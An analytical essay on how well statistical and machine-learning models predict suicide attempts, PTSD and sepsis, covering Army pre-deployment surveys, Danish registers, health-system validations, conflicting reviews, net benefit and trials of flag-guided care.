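Flagging the top 5% would identify about 22 of the soldiers who went on to attempt suicide and about 360 who did not. About 80 attempts would occur among the soldiers not flagged.

Soldiers with nine or more mental health visits in the previous year had 3.6 times the odds of an attempt, and previously married soldiers had 2.7 times the odds. Men had about half the odds of women, and the odds fell with age and with better relationships. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for nine or more visits runs from 2.0 to 6.5) and hard to interpret. The abstract lists a history of brain injury as a risk factor, but the only significant brain-injury result in the model is that soldiers whose worst injury was very mild had lower odds.

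Zuromski and colleagues expected a forecast over a shorter period to rank soldiers better, because people's circumstances change, but to have a lower PPV. If a fifth of the attempts occurred in the first six months and the ranking stayed the same, the PPV for the top 5% would fall from about 5.5% to about 1.1%.

### Is the AUC of 0.75 too high?

Zuromski and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and pooled the scores from all the folds into one ROC curve. They describe cross-validating the final models, but do not mention repeating the three-step predictor selection within each fold. If they selected predictors only once, using all 103 attempts, then data from the held-out soldiers influenced the selection, and the AUC overstates how well the model would discriminate among new soldiers. The same concern applies to Super Learner, because the team gave it only measures that had passed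 the first step.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of the survey measures were unrelated to suicide attempts and to one another. About five would pass a 5% significance test by chance. With normally distributed measures and 103 events, a model of those five would have a cross-validated AUC of about 0.62, though its true AUC would be 0.50. If the team added the five to real predictors that had an AUC of 0.73 on their own, the cross-validated AUC would be about 0.75, but the AUC for new soldiers would be about 0.70 because the useless measures add noise to the ranking. Pooling the folds tends to lower the AUC, but with this many events the effect should be tiny.

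The regression models also adjusted for which follow-up surveys each soldier completed. This is reasonable when estimating odds ratios, since an attempt by a soldier who answered neither survey would be counted only if it appeared in the records. But an army cannot know before deployment who will answer a survey afterwards. If the scores used for the AUC include this information, the AUC may overstate how well a forecast made before deployment could discriminate.

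An AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore a more cautious estimate for similar soldiers. The accuracy of the predicted probabilities is harder to judge, because the main text gives no calibration result. In the top group, 5.5% of soldiers attempted suicide, but the model could have predicted 3%, 5% or 10% for them. The model also may not predict suicide deaths. Zuromski and colleagues excluded soldiers who died by suicide because there were too few to study, and they caution that deaths may have different predictors.

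### PTSD in the same brigades

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is far more common than suicide attempts, which makes it easier to study and a useful comparison. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Prediction Model of Posttraumatic Stress* (Papini, Norman and colleagues, 2023) used the same pre-deployment survey to predict which soldiers would have PTSD two to nine months after returning. Of the 4,771 soldiers who completed both relevant follow-up surveys, 746 had PTSD (15.4% after weighting).

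The survey answers gave 801 candidate predictors. Papini and colleagues developed their models on two brigades, with 466 cases of PTSD, and kept the third brigade, with 280 cases, for a final test. In cross-validation, the models had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.76. The team chose a boosting model with 58 predictors, which had an AUC of 0.74 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.77) in the third brigade.

This is stronger evidence than the suicide-attempt study provides, because the third brigade had no influence on the choice of predictors or algorithm. The test was still fairly easy because, although the third brigade came from a different part of the United States, its soldiers answered the same questions in the same winter and went to the same war.

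The two models rank soldiers about equally well, yet their PPVs are very different:

| | Suicide attempts | PTSD, third brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| AUC | 0.75–0.77 | 0.74 |
| Share of soldiers flagged | 10% | 11.6% |
| Sensitivity | 34–40% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.6–4.2 | 3.4 |
| PPV | 4.4–5.1% | 39.5% |

A flag from the PTSD model is about eight times as likely to be correct, although the model's likelihood ratio is slightly lower. The higher event rate accounts for the whole difference. If PTSD affected only 1.3% of soldiers and the likelihood ratio stayed at 3.4, the PPV would be 4.3%.

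The PTSD model's probabilities were also reasonably accurate. Its expected calibration error in the third brigade was 0.032, so predicted and observed rates differed by about three percentage points on average, or a fifth of the event rate. Papini and colleagues call this good calibration, which seems fair for deciding whom to offer extra screening. They also had enough cases (280) for a meaningful check.

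### Seven harms predicted from one survey

Rosellini, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Predeployment predictors of psychiatric disorder-symptoms and interpersonal violence during combat deployment*, predicted seven outcomes in these brigades from 273 survey and administrative variables. They chose the variables from earlier research and combined 14 algorithms in Super Learner. Their results, from ten-fold cross-validation, show how weakly AUC and PPV are related when event rates differ:

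| Outcome during deployment | Event rate | AUC | Sensitivity, top 5% | PPV, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidality | 1.5% | 0.86 | 44.8% | 13.0% |
| Major depression | 5.5% | 0.88 | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| Generalized anxiety | 5.6% | 0.85 | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Six or more anger attacks | 5.7% | 0.79 | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| Bullying or hazing by own unit | 6.4% | 0.80 | 27.1% | 34.7% |
| Getting into a fight | 11.2% | 0.75 | 19.6% | 44.0% |
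| Head injury | 21.1% | 0.74 | 13.2% | 55.5% |

Head injury has the highest PPV despite having the lowest AUC, while the lowest PPV is for suicidality, which has the second-highest AUC. The low sensitivity for head injury also comes partly from the event rate. Because 21.1% of soldiers were injured, even a perfect ranking could place only 24% of the injuries in the top 5%.

Suicidality here means suicidal thoughts that a soldier had difficulty controlling, together with an intention to act or dangerous behaviour linked to a wish to die. It affected 107 soldiers, almost the same number as attempted suicide in the study by Zuromski and colleagues, but the AUC for suicidality was about 0.1 higher. One likely reason is the shorter period, a tour of about ten months. Another is that soldiers reported all seven outcomes themselves after coming home. Someone who readily reports distress will tend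 to do so in both surveys, so the model may partly be predicting how people answer questions.

Rosellini and colleagues compared Super Learner with logistic regressions that used only one earlier symptom or problem. For depression, a scale of recent symptoms had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.88 for Super Learner. For suicidality, the figures were 0.72 and 0.86. Super Learner also used more than 200 additional variables, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the algorithm.

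These results also cannot independently confirm the other two studies, because all three drew on the same brigades, baseline survey and tour. Anything unusual about that tour would affect all three.

### Smaller cohorts and blood tests

Researchers have asked whether adding biological measurements to questionnaires would improve the ranking. *Pre-deployment risk factors for PTSD in active-duty personnel deployed to Afghanistan* (Schultebraucks, Qian and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires, computerised tests of attention and memory, and blood samples collected from 473 soldiers at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, before a tour that began in February 2014. The analysis started with 105 candidate predictors. Three to six months after returning, 36 of the soldiers had symptom scores high enough for a provisional diagnosis of PTSD.

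The team randomly assigned a quarter of the soldiers to a test set, which contained only nine of the 36 cases. A random forest had an AUC of 0.78 (interval 0.67 to 0.89), and a support vector machine had an AUC of 0.88 (interval 0.78 to 0.98). The support vector machine's sensitivity of 0.89 means it identified eight of the nine cases, so one more miss would have lowered its sensitivity to 0.78. At its specificity of 0.79, it would also have flagged about 23 of the 109 soldiers without PTSD, for a PPV of about 26%.

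Schultebraucks and colleagues calculated that their test set was large enough to distinguish an AUC above 0.78 from chance. Measuring the AUC accurately, or showing that one kind of predictor improves on another, is much harder. Papini and colleagues report that the Fort Campbell models had AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.69 when restricted to self-report. The blood and cognitive tests may therefore have helped, but nine cases are too few to be confident that they did.

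The study also predicted which soldiers would follow an "increasing" course of symptoms, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87. However, the researchers sorted soldiers into courses using three symptom scores, one of them taken before deployment. Soldiers on the increasing course already averaged 14 points at that stage, compared with fewer than 3 for the others, so a model could predict this outcome partly by detecting existing distress.

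### Danish soldiers and national registers

Studies of Danish soldiers have found both the highest AUC for long-term PTSD and some of the lowest AUCs for any deployment outcome. Karstoft, Statnikov and colleagues studied Danish soldiers sent to Afghanistan in *Early identification of posttraumatic stress following military deployment* (2015). Papini and colleagues report that this study had a sample of 561 soldiers and an AUC of 0.84 (interval 0.81 to 0.87) from pre-deployment questionnaires.

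That interval looks too narrow. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a sample of 561 soldiers could give such a precise AUC only if about half of them had the outcome. But roughly 10% of Danish soldiers report severe PTSD symptoms two and a half years after returning from Afghanistan. The interval may describe how much the AUC varied between repeated random splits, and the AUC would vary much more between samples of soldiers.

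*Forecasting military mental health in a complete sample of Danish military personnel* (Nissen, Tsamardinos and colleagues, 2021) used national registers to study all 27,594 Danes who deployed for the first time between 1992 and 2013. Within six and a half years of coming home, 2,175 of them (8%) had received a psychiatric diagnosis or psychiatric medication. Four machine-learning methods, using 21 predictors from before or at deployment, had AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.68. The best model had a positive predictive value of 16%, meaning that 16% of the people it flagged went on to receive a diagnosis or medication, twice the rate in the whole cohort.

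Because there were more than 2,000 events, chance can explain little of the gap between these AUCs and 0.84, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. Registers contain no self-reports about sleep, mood or friendships, and they miss people who never seek treatment. The register study also covered two decades and several wars. Its major advantage is that it lost no participants to unanswered questionnaires.

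Another Danish study helps to separate the effect of timing from that of the algorithm. *Applicability of an Automated Model and Parameter Selection in the Prediction of Screening-Level PTSD* (Karstoft, Tsamardinos and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires from six to eight months after soldiers had returned, so its models are not pre-deployment forecasts. The models' inputs included danger during the tour and the soldiers' symptoms when they answered the questionnaires. Even with this information, the AUC was 0.77 for PTSD symptoms two and a half years after return and 0.78 at six and a half years.

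These models worked about as well for other groups of soldiers. A model trained on soldiers who deployed in 2009 had an AUC of 0.79 when the team applied it to a 2013 group with different missions and a different level of threat. This suggests that a model can still rank soldiers by risk several years later in the same war, but the study did not test whether it could do so in another war.

### Soldiers leaving the service

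Leaving the Army is another dangerous transition with a known date. *Predicting suicide attempts among U.S. Army soldiers after leaving active duty* (Stanley, Chu and colleagues, 2022) used STARRS surveys, Army records and data on where soldiers lived, all from before they left. In 119 of 8,899 survey responses, the person reported a suicide attempt in the previous 12 months, a weighted rate of 1.0%.

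The model, fitted to 70% of the data, had an AUC of 0.74 on the rest, with a standard error of 0.06 and so a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.86. The 15% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 65% of the attempts, at a PPV of 2.6%. Models restricted to administrative records did much worse, with an AUC of 0.63 at best, which matches the pre-deployment finding that records added nothing to survey answers.

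Ranking was better when the measurements were recent. The AUC was 0.95 for people whose last Army survey was less than three years earlier and 0.74 for those whose last survey was at least four years earlier. The direction is plausible, but the group with recent surveys had only 565 members, which would mean about six attempts at a 1% event rate.

The model's expected calibration error was 0.003, nearly a third of the event rate. Stanley and colleagues cite this error as evidence of excellent calibration, but predicting zero risk for everyone would have given an error of only about 0.010. Relative to the event rate, the model's error was larger than that of the PTSD model, which had an error of 0.032. A second measure, based on a smooth calibration curve instead of bins, gave 0.005, or half the event rate.

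Studying suicide deaths takes a much larger population. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) used administrative data on soldiers who left between 2010 and 2019. University of Hawaii at Manoa's *New AI model helps predict veteran suicide risk* reports 2,084 suicides among more than 800,000 soldiers, or about 0.26% over up to a decade. At that rate, a cohort the size of the three brigades would have about 20 deaths. The 2024 study concludes that its model predicts suicide with meaningful accuracy, but that judging its cost-effectiveness would take more information about the interventions.

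### Small gains from complex models

Across these cohorts, replacing regression with flexible algorithms seldom changed the AUC by much. For suicide attempts, Super Learner's AUC was 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. For PTSD, an ensemble using all 801 predictors, an elastic net using 196 and the boosting model using 58 performed almost equally well. Their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was between 0.372 and 0.375, while predicting the event rate for everyone would have given about 0.42. Karstoft and colleagues trained more than 400,000 models for each outcome in their 2020 study and found that ridge regression did as well as the top-ranked random forests.

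Flexible algorithms may add little over simple models because the questionnaires contain little information beyond what a weighted sum can capture. Alternatively, the cohorts may have too few events for flexible algorithms to find the remaining information. Such algorithms can need hundreds of events per predictor, and the suicide-attempt study had 103 events in total. The PTSD result is somewhat better evidence for the first explanation, but 466 cases are still few for 801 predictors. For now, a short questionnaire and a simple model provide nearly all the discrimination that these studies have demonstrated.

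### What happens after the survey

A pre-deployment survey cannot record what will happen on the tour. In the Fort Campbell cohort, soldiers with provisional PTSD later reported combat experiences averaging 30 points on a combat scale, compared with 24 for the others. *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members* followed 57,841 people, of whom 235 had a documented non-fatal suicide attempt. This group was more likely than the rest to report each of the 13 combat experiences in the survey.

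Neither comparison shows how much of the risk combat causes. Soldiers in certain jobs may differ before they leave, and someone with PTSD may remember a tour differently. The 2015 Danish study provides better evidence. Adding measurements taken immediately after the tour to the pre-deployment forecast raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. The increase suggests that some useful information did not exist before departure, although the later questionnaire may also have picked up early symptoms of PTSD.

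Cohort studies also lose participants. Only 60% of the soldiers in the suicide-attempt study completed every follow-up survey. Records covered the others, but nearly half of all known attempts appeared only in surveys, so the study probably missed some attempts by soldiers who did not answer. Papini and colleagues had to leave out soldiers without both follow-ups. Both teams gave more weight to respondents who resembled the missing soldiers. This corrects for differences in recorded features, but not for soldiers who stopped answering because their health had worsened in ways the baseline data did not predict.

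### Answers given in confidence

STARRS promised soldiers that their answers would stay confidential, so Zuromski and colleagues conclude that anyone building a working model would have to repeat the study with soldiers who knew that the Army could identify them. Those soldiers would probably answer less frankly. Stoltenberg, Nissen and colleagues note in *Effect of Predeployment Psychiatric Diagnoses on Postdeployment Long-Term Sickness Absence* that soldiers may hide mental health problems for fear of not being allowed to deploy.

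The Army's own screening data suggest that the problem is serious. *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available* (Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,042,796 annual health assessments of 452,473 soldiers. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal at an assessment made 95% of the suicide attempts in the following six months. Some of them probably told the truth and became suicidal later. Direct questions can fail in confidential surveys too. In the study by Rosellini and colleagues, recent suicidality before the tour, used alone, predicted suicidality during it with an AUC of 0.47.

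Naifeh and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.794 (standard error 0.009) using a penalised regression with many administrative predictors. The quarter of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 69.5% of attempts. Administrative records looked nearly useless in the smaller STARRS studies, but this model was trained on a much larger data set with far more events. It also forecast risk over six months instead of 30, which should make ranking easier.

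*SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Army's current plans for a prevention programme that uses models of this kind to select soldiers for group training after annual health assessments and for individual support after psychiatric hospital stays. Trials planned for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 will test whether the interventions reduce suicidal behaviour. The programme does not include a pre-deployment survey.

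## Tests on later patients and reviews of many models

Health systems hold records of millions of visits, so researchers can fit a suicide model to one period and test it on the next. They cannot do this with a survey of three brigades that went to the same war in the same year. In one very large test, a model ranked later patients almost as well as it had in cross-validation. But reviewers disagree about whether such models are useful, largely because they judge them by different measures.

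### Thirteen million mental health visits

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, studied outpatient mental health visits at seven US health systems. They developed a model on 9,610,318 visits from 2009 to 2014 and tested it on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017. Suicide followed 2,318 visits within 90 days in the first period and 710 in the second, or about 24 and 19 per 100,000 visits.

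The model was a random forest with more than a hundred predictors, including diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. Coley and colleagues estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation and by bootstrap optimism correction with 500 resamples. They then applied the finished forest to the later visits:

| | Cross-validation | Bootstrap correction | Later visits |
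|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 95% interval for AUC | 0.81–0.85 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Sensitivity, top 5% | 33.9% | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| Sensitivity, top 10% | 50.5% | 63.2% | 53.0% |

Cross-validation estimates were close to the results for the later visits on every measure. The bootstrap overestimated the AUC by about 0.07, and its interval was entirely above the interval for the later visits.

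Coley and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the bootstrap's training and test data, since about 63% of the cases used to test each refitted model were also used to train it. Suppose a random forest has an AUC of 0.95 on its training cases and 0.80 on new ones. When events are rare, its AUC on the original data would be roughly 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.80, or 0.89. The estimated optimism would be 0.06 instead of 0.15, and the corrected AUC would be 0.89 instead of 0.80.

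The overlap matters little for a simple regression with plenty of data, because it performs almost equally well on its training cases and on new ones. A forest can fit its training cases much more closely. But Coley and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because their study also differed from earlier ones in event rate, sample size and number of predictors.

Even this data set contains fewer independent events than it seems to. One suicide can follow several visits by the same person, and each visit counts as an event. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, 710 independent events would give an interval of about 0.79 to 0.83 for the later AUC. Coley and colleagues calculated the actual interval by resampling people rather than visits, and it is as wide as the formula would give for about 160 independent events.

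More data did not improve the ranking. The forest fitted to everyone had an AUC of 0.811 on the later visits, and a second forest, fitted to a random half of the people, had an AUC of 0.814. More elaborate models may not help either. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model of suicide risk with neural networks, random forests and a combination of methods that used more detailed histories, and found no improvement. Health records may contain little further information about who is at risk, at least in the form these models use.

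The ranking also held up despite a large change in the records. The share of visits by patients who had a depression questionnaire on record from the past year rose from 13.5% to 43.3%, because some health systems began recommending it at every visit. But both periods covered the same seven health systems, and the study reports no calibration results. If patients' features had stayed the same, a model calibrated to the first period would have predicted about 27% too many suicides in the second, because the event rate fell.

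### An error in the PPV table

Coley and colleagues' table of PPVs appears to have the wrong unit. It lists the later PPV for the top 10% of visits as 9.1 suicides per 100,000. That is lower than the average of 19 per 100,000 for all later visits, even though the top 10% included 53% of the events.

The PPV can be estimated from the other published numbers. In the later period, 53% of the 710 events is about 376, and a tenth of the 3,754,137 visits is about 375,414, so the PPV is about 100 per 100,000, or 0.1%. Reading the table as "per 10,000" gives 91 per 100,000, which fits if slightly more than a tenth of the later visits passed a threshold set on the earlier ones. The other rows also fit when read as "per 10,000".

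This error seems to have affected a later review. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, by Spittal and colleagues, lists the model with a PPV of 13.9% and a likelihood ratio of 853.5. The 13.9 is Coley and colleagues' entry for the top 5% of later visits, and Bayes' rule gives a ratio of 853.5 if it is read as a percentage. The correct PPV is about 0.14% and the correct ratio about 7. The model supplies one of the 12 estimates in the review's pooled results for suicide in cohort studies, so those results may be somewhat too favourable.

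### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies, published up to April 2025, of machine-learning models that predict self-harm or suicide. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who should get intensive treatment, and that the models do no better than older risk scales. In cohort studies, the pooled sensitivity was 45% to 46%, so the models classified as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

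A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They examined 167 models, including ordinary regressions, and 29 external validations. The median AUC was 0.82 in the development studies and 0.81 in the external validations. They describe this performance as comparable to that of models for heart disease and COVID-19, and call blanket criticism of suicide models unsupported by evidence.

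The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest. Spittal and colleagues also call the models' AUCs good (0.80 for self-harm in cohort studies). They object to the models' sensitivity and PPV, which depend on the threshold. When a study offered several thresholds, they used the one that flags the top 5%. With normally distributed scores, a model needs an AUC of about 0.88 to detect half of all events while flagging 5% of non-events. The models therefore miss most cases partly because of the choice of threshold.

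For suicide deaths, Spittal and colleagues give a pooled AUC of 0.69, while the median AUC in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' external validations was 0.76. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Spittal and colleagues' other results, because a sensitivity of 45% at their pooled specificity of 95% would normally imply an AUC of about 0.86. Their list of extracted data includes hits and false alarms at a single threshold but not AUCs, so they probably estimated the whole curve from one point per study. Seyedsalehi and colleagues used the AUCs that each study reported.

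The reviews also cover different studies. Spittal and colleagues searched for "machine learning" and excluded self-reported outcomes. Seyedsalehi and colleagues stopped looking for new models in November 2021, but until October 2024 they added external validations of the models they had already found. Neither review includes OxSATS, the Swedish model for patients treated for self-harm. The claim that machine learning does no better than older scales is based on comparing results across reviews of different patients, which is weaker evidence than testing both on the same people.

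The favourable median AUC also has problems. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167 models, and those 14 were probably not a random sample, so the similarity between 0.82 and 0.81 does not show that a typical model keeps its AUC in new patients. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study, and all but two of the external validations, at high risk of bias. Some models could never work in practice because they used data recorded right up to the suicide attempt, and nobody knows the date of an attempt in advance.

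Calibration is the largest gap. It was assessed for only 15 of the 167 development studies' models and in only 9 of the 29 external validations. Seyedsalehi and colleagues single out five models as adequate in both discrimination and calibration. One is OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. The other four predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a medical visit. Yet the two that predict deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for patients above the 99.5th percentile, whom a health service would be most likely to act on.

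Both review teams include people with a stake in the answer. Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the favourable review, led the development of OxMIS and OxSATS. Gregory Carter, who co-wrote the critical one, led the Australian and New Zealand guideline on self-harm, one of several that do not recommend allocating treatment by predicted risk.

### The dispute over low PPV

Critics had cited low PPV as a weakness of suicide models before these reviews. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an AUC of at least 0.80, but for suicide deaths most had a PPV of 1% or less. The review concludes that the models' "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0" and that they are not ready for clinical use.

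*Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models* (Simon, Shortreed and Coley, 2019) is a reply in the same journal. In *Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation as a Predictor of Suicidal Behavior* (2019), published a month earlier, Simon had defended a depression questionnaire against a similar complaint. Among people with psychotic disorders, those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day had a 3.5% risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. Simon points out that US guidelines recommend tamoxifen for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 3%, and statins for people whose ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event exceeds 10%. A clinician only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to ask more questions, not whether a patient will attempt suicide.

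The comparison is fair as far as risk goes, but trials have measured how much statins and tamoxifen reduce that risk. The case for acting on a suicide flag depends on how well the available help works. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a review by Kessler and colleagues, makes this point and takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good, but that nobody can judge the value of better ones without evidence about the interventions. It also rejects sensitivity and PPV as the test of a tool's value.

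PPV also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020), Kessler and colleagues trained models on veterans' earlier discharges from psychiatric hospitals and tested them on later ones. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 0.12% died by suicide in the first week and 1.2% within a year. The first-week figure is equivalent to 6.1 deaths per 100 patient-years, five times the rate over the whole year. A week of help therefore reaches more people in danger just after discharge than in an average week of that year. Comparing the two PPVs without adjusting for follow-up time would make the first week look like the less useful time to intervene.

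The same study found that the model trained to predict suicide within a year was also the best at predicting suicide within a month. Its AUC for the first month was 0.82, against 0.68 for the model trained on that month alone. Kessler and colleagues suggest that the larger number of suicides over a year may explain the difference. When events are rare, training on a longer period can help more than training on the exact period of interest.

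PPV remains low with newer algorithms. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) reports that the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 45% of suicides within 180 days, at a PPV of 1.6%.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the argument about PPV into numbers. It counts the true cases that a model flags and subtracts the false alarms, after weighting them by how much harm a needless intervention does:

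net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of cases and t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which someone would act. A threshold of 5% means that helping one true case is worth 19 needless interventions, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 is 19.

Suppose a clinic flags 1,000 patients at a PPV of 5%, which gives 50 true cases and 950 false alarms. Acting on the flags is worthwhile only if helping one true case outweighs 19 needless interventions. A clinic willing to make 50 unneeded phone calls to reach one patient in danger would count the 950 false alarms as equal to 19 true cases, leaving a net benefit equal to helping 31. A clinic considering compulsory admission might accept only nine false alarms per true case. It would count the 950 false alarms as equal to about 106 true cases, which outweighs the benefit of helping 50.

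*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) reports a PPV of 5.4% for suicide attempts in the top 5% of mental health visits, but only 0.26% for deaths. Intervening to prevent deaths alone would be justified only if the benefit of helping one true case outweighed the harm of about 380 needless interventions.

Helping a true case does not always prevent the event. If the help prevents one attempt in ten, intervening with all 1,000 flagged patients at a PPV of 5% would prevent five attempts, or one for every 200 interventions. That may still be worthwhile. Kessler and colleagues note that doctors prescribe statins to some people with an annual risk of only 0.75%, although preventing one case of cardiovascular disease takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment.

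Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, cite an economic analysis that calculated the PPVs at which two interventions would become cost-effective in US primary care, assuming a specificity of 95%:

| Intervention | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

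In Coley and colleagues' later period, the top 5% of visits had a PPV of about 0.14% for deaths. If these thresholds also hold in mental health clinics and over 90 days, that PPV would be high enough to justify phone calls but not a course of therapy.

A model also has to do better than both helping everyone and helping no one. When an intervention has few enough drawbacks, helping everyone is best, because any threshold leaves out some people who would have benefited. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* (2025) shows this among people prescribed opioid substitutes. Screening everyone did as well as using the model at thresholds up to 0.06%, which means accepting nearly 1,700 needless screenings for each true case. Above that threshold, the model had the higher net benefit.

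Spittal and colleagues want every patient treated for self-harm to receive an assessment of needs and proven aftercare, regardless of predicted risk. Their case is strong for a brief safety plan in an emergency department, where the event rate is high and the plan costs little. It is weaker for months of intensive case management, which few services could offer to everyone. They reply that a high threshold directs expensive care mostly to people who do not need it and leaves out most of those who do. Both points are true of almost any model of a rare event, and neither shows whether the model allocates care better than clinicians would without it.

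Net benefit also depends on calibration. If a clinic acts at a predicted risk of 5% but the model overestimates risk threefold, patients flagged at 5% have a true risk of about 1.7%. Among them, there are about 59 false alarms per true case, rather than the 19 the clinic accepts. Health services cannot rule this out because too few suicide models have had their calibration tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

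A model can fail in new hospitals even when the event is fairly common. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic's documentation gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

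At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the cases it caught, so the alerts seldom gave them information that could have changed treatment.

This PPV is about 120 times that of Coley and colleagues' suicide model in its top 10% of visits, because sepsis affected 7% of the stays in Michigan, while suicide followed only 0.02% of the later mental health visits. Yet the sepsis model discriminates much less well, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with about 5 for the suicide model.

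A later Michigan study suggests one reason for the gap between Epic's figures and Wong and colleagues' results. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and treatment, and those orders enter the record the model uses to calculate its score, so the higher AUC partly reflects what doctors already suspected.

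Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Local training can correct for differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

Even with its modest AUC, the first version may have helped patients in the right setting. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in an emergency department in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for only some patients. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The trial tested the alerts together with the pharmacists' response. Alerts in an emergency department may also arrive early enough to act on.

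### When a flag changes the outcome

Once clinicians act on a model's flags, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients would attempt suicide without extra help. A model flags 1,000 patients, including 50 of those 100, and the help they receive prevents 20 of the 50 attempts:

| | Flags ignored | Flags acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts among flagged patients | 50 | 30 |
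| Attempts among other patients | 50 | 50 |
| PPV | 5% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 37.5% |
| Observed ÷ expected attempts, if the model was calibrated | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The model has not changed, but it now appears to discriminate worse and to overestimate risk. If a hospital retrained it on the new records, the model would underestimate the risk these patients face without help, and it might stop flagging them.

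Flags can also make a model look better than it is. A sepsis alert prompts blood tests, which reveal infections that might otherwise go unrecorded. A suicide flag may lead clinicians to ask about past attempts and write down the answers. The recorded event rate among flagged patients then rises because staff looked more carefully.

Researchers can avoid both problems by running a model silently, which means calculating scores without showing them to anyone. Coley and colleagues' test was similar, since they scored past visits. Even silent tests measure risk under existing care, so if clinicians already recognise and protect some high-risk patients, a model that identifies the same people will appear to raise false alarms.

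A silent test also cannot show whether acting on the flags helps patients. To find out, researchers need a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, whose flags stay hidden or produce no extra help. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the flags and the response to them, and the group with hidden flags still provides a fair test of the model's accuracy.

### Trials in which flags guided care

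As of March 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no prospective study of how using a suicide prediction model affects patients. The closest evidence came from REACH VET, a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that, according to Kessler and colleagues, directs preventive care to about 35,000 high-risk patients a year. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared flagged veterans with others just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. They found that the programme was associated with more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts. Veterans were not flagged at random, so other changes in care could explain part of the difference.

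Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, randomised how doctors received the flags. Their model flagged 596 visits, about 8% of the total, at three neurology clinics in Tennessee. Doctors decided to screen the patient for suicide risk in 42% of visits when an alert interrupted their work, but in only 4% when the same information was in the patient's chart. A model's flags may therefore have almost no effect if doctors can easily overlook them. The trial could not show whether screening prevented suicide attempts, because neither group had any recorded attempts in the following 30 days.

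A trial would need about 630 suicide deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. At a PPV of 0.14%, that means roughly half a million flagged visits, even if every visit involved a different person. If the trial measured suicide attempts instead, with a PPV of 5.4%, it would need about 13,000 flagged visits.

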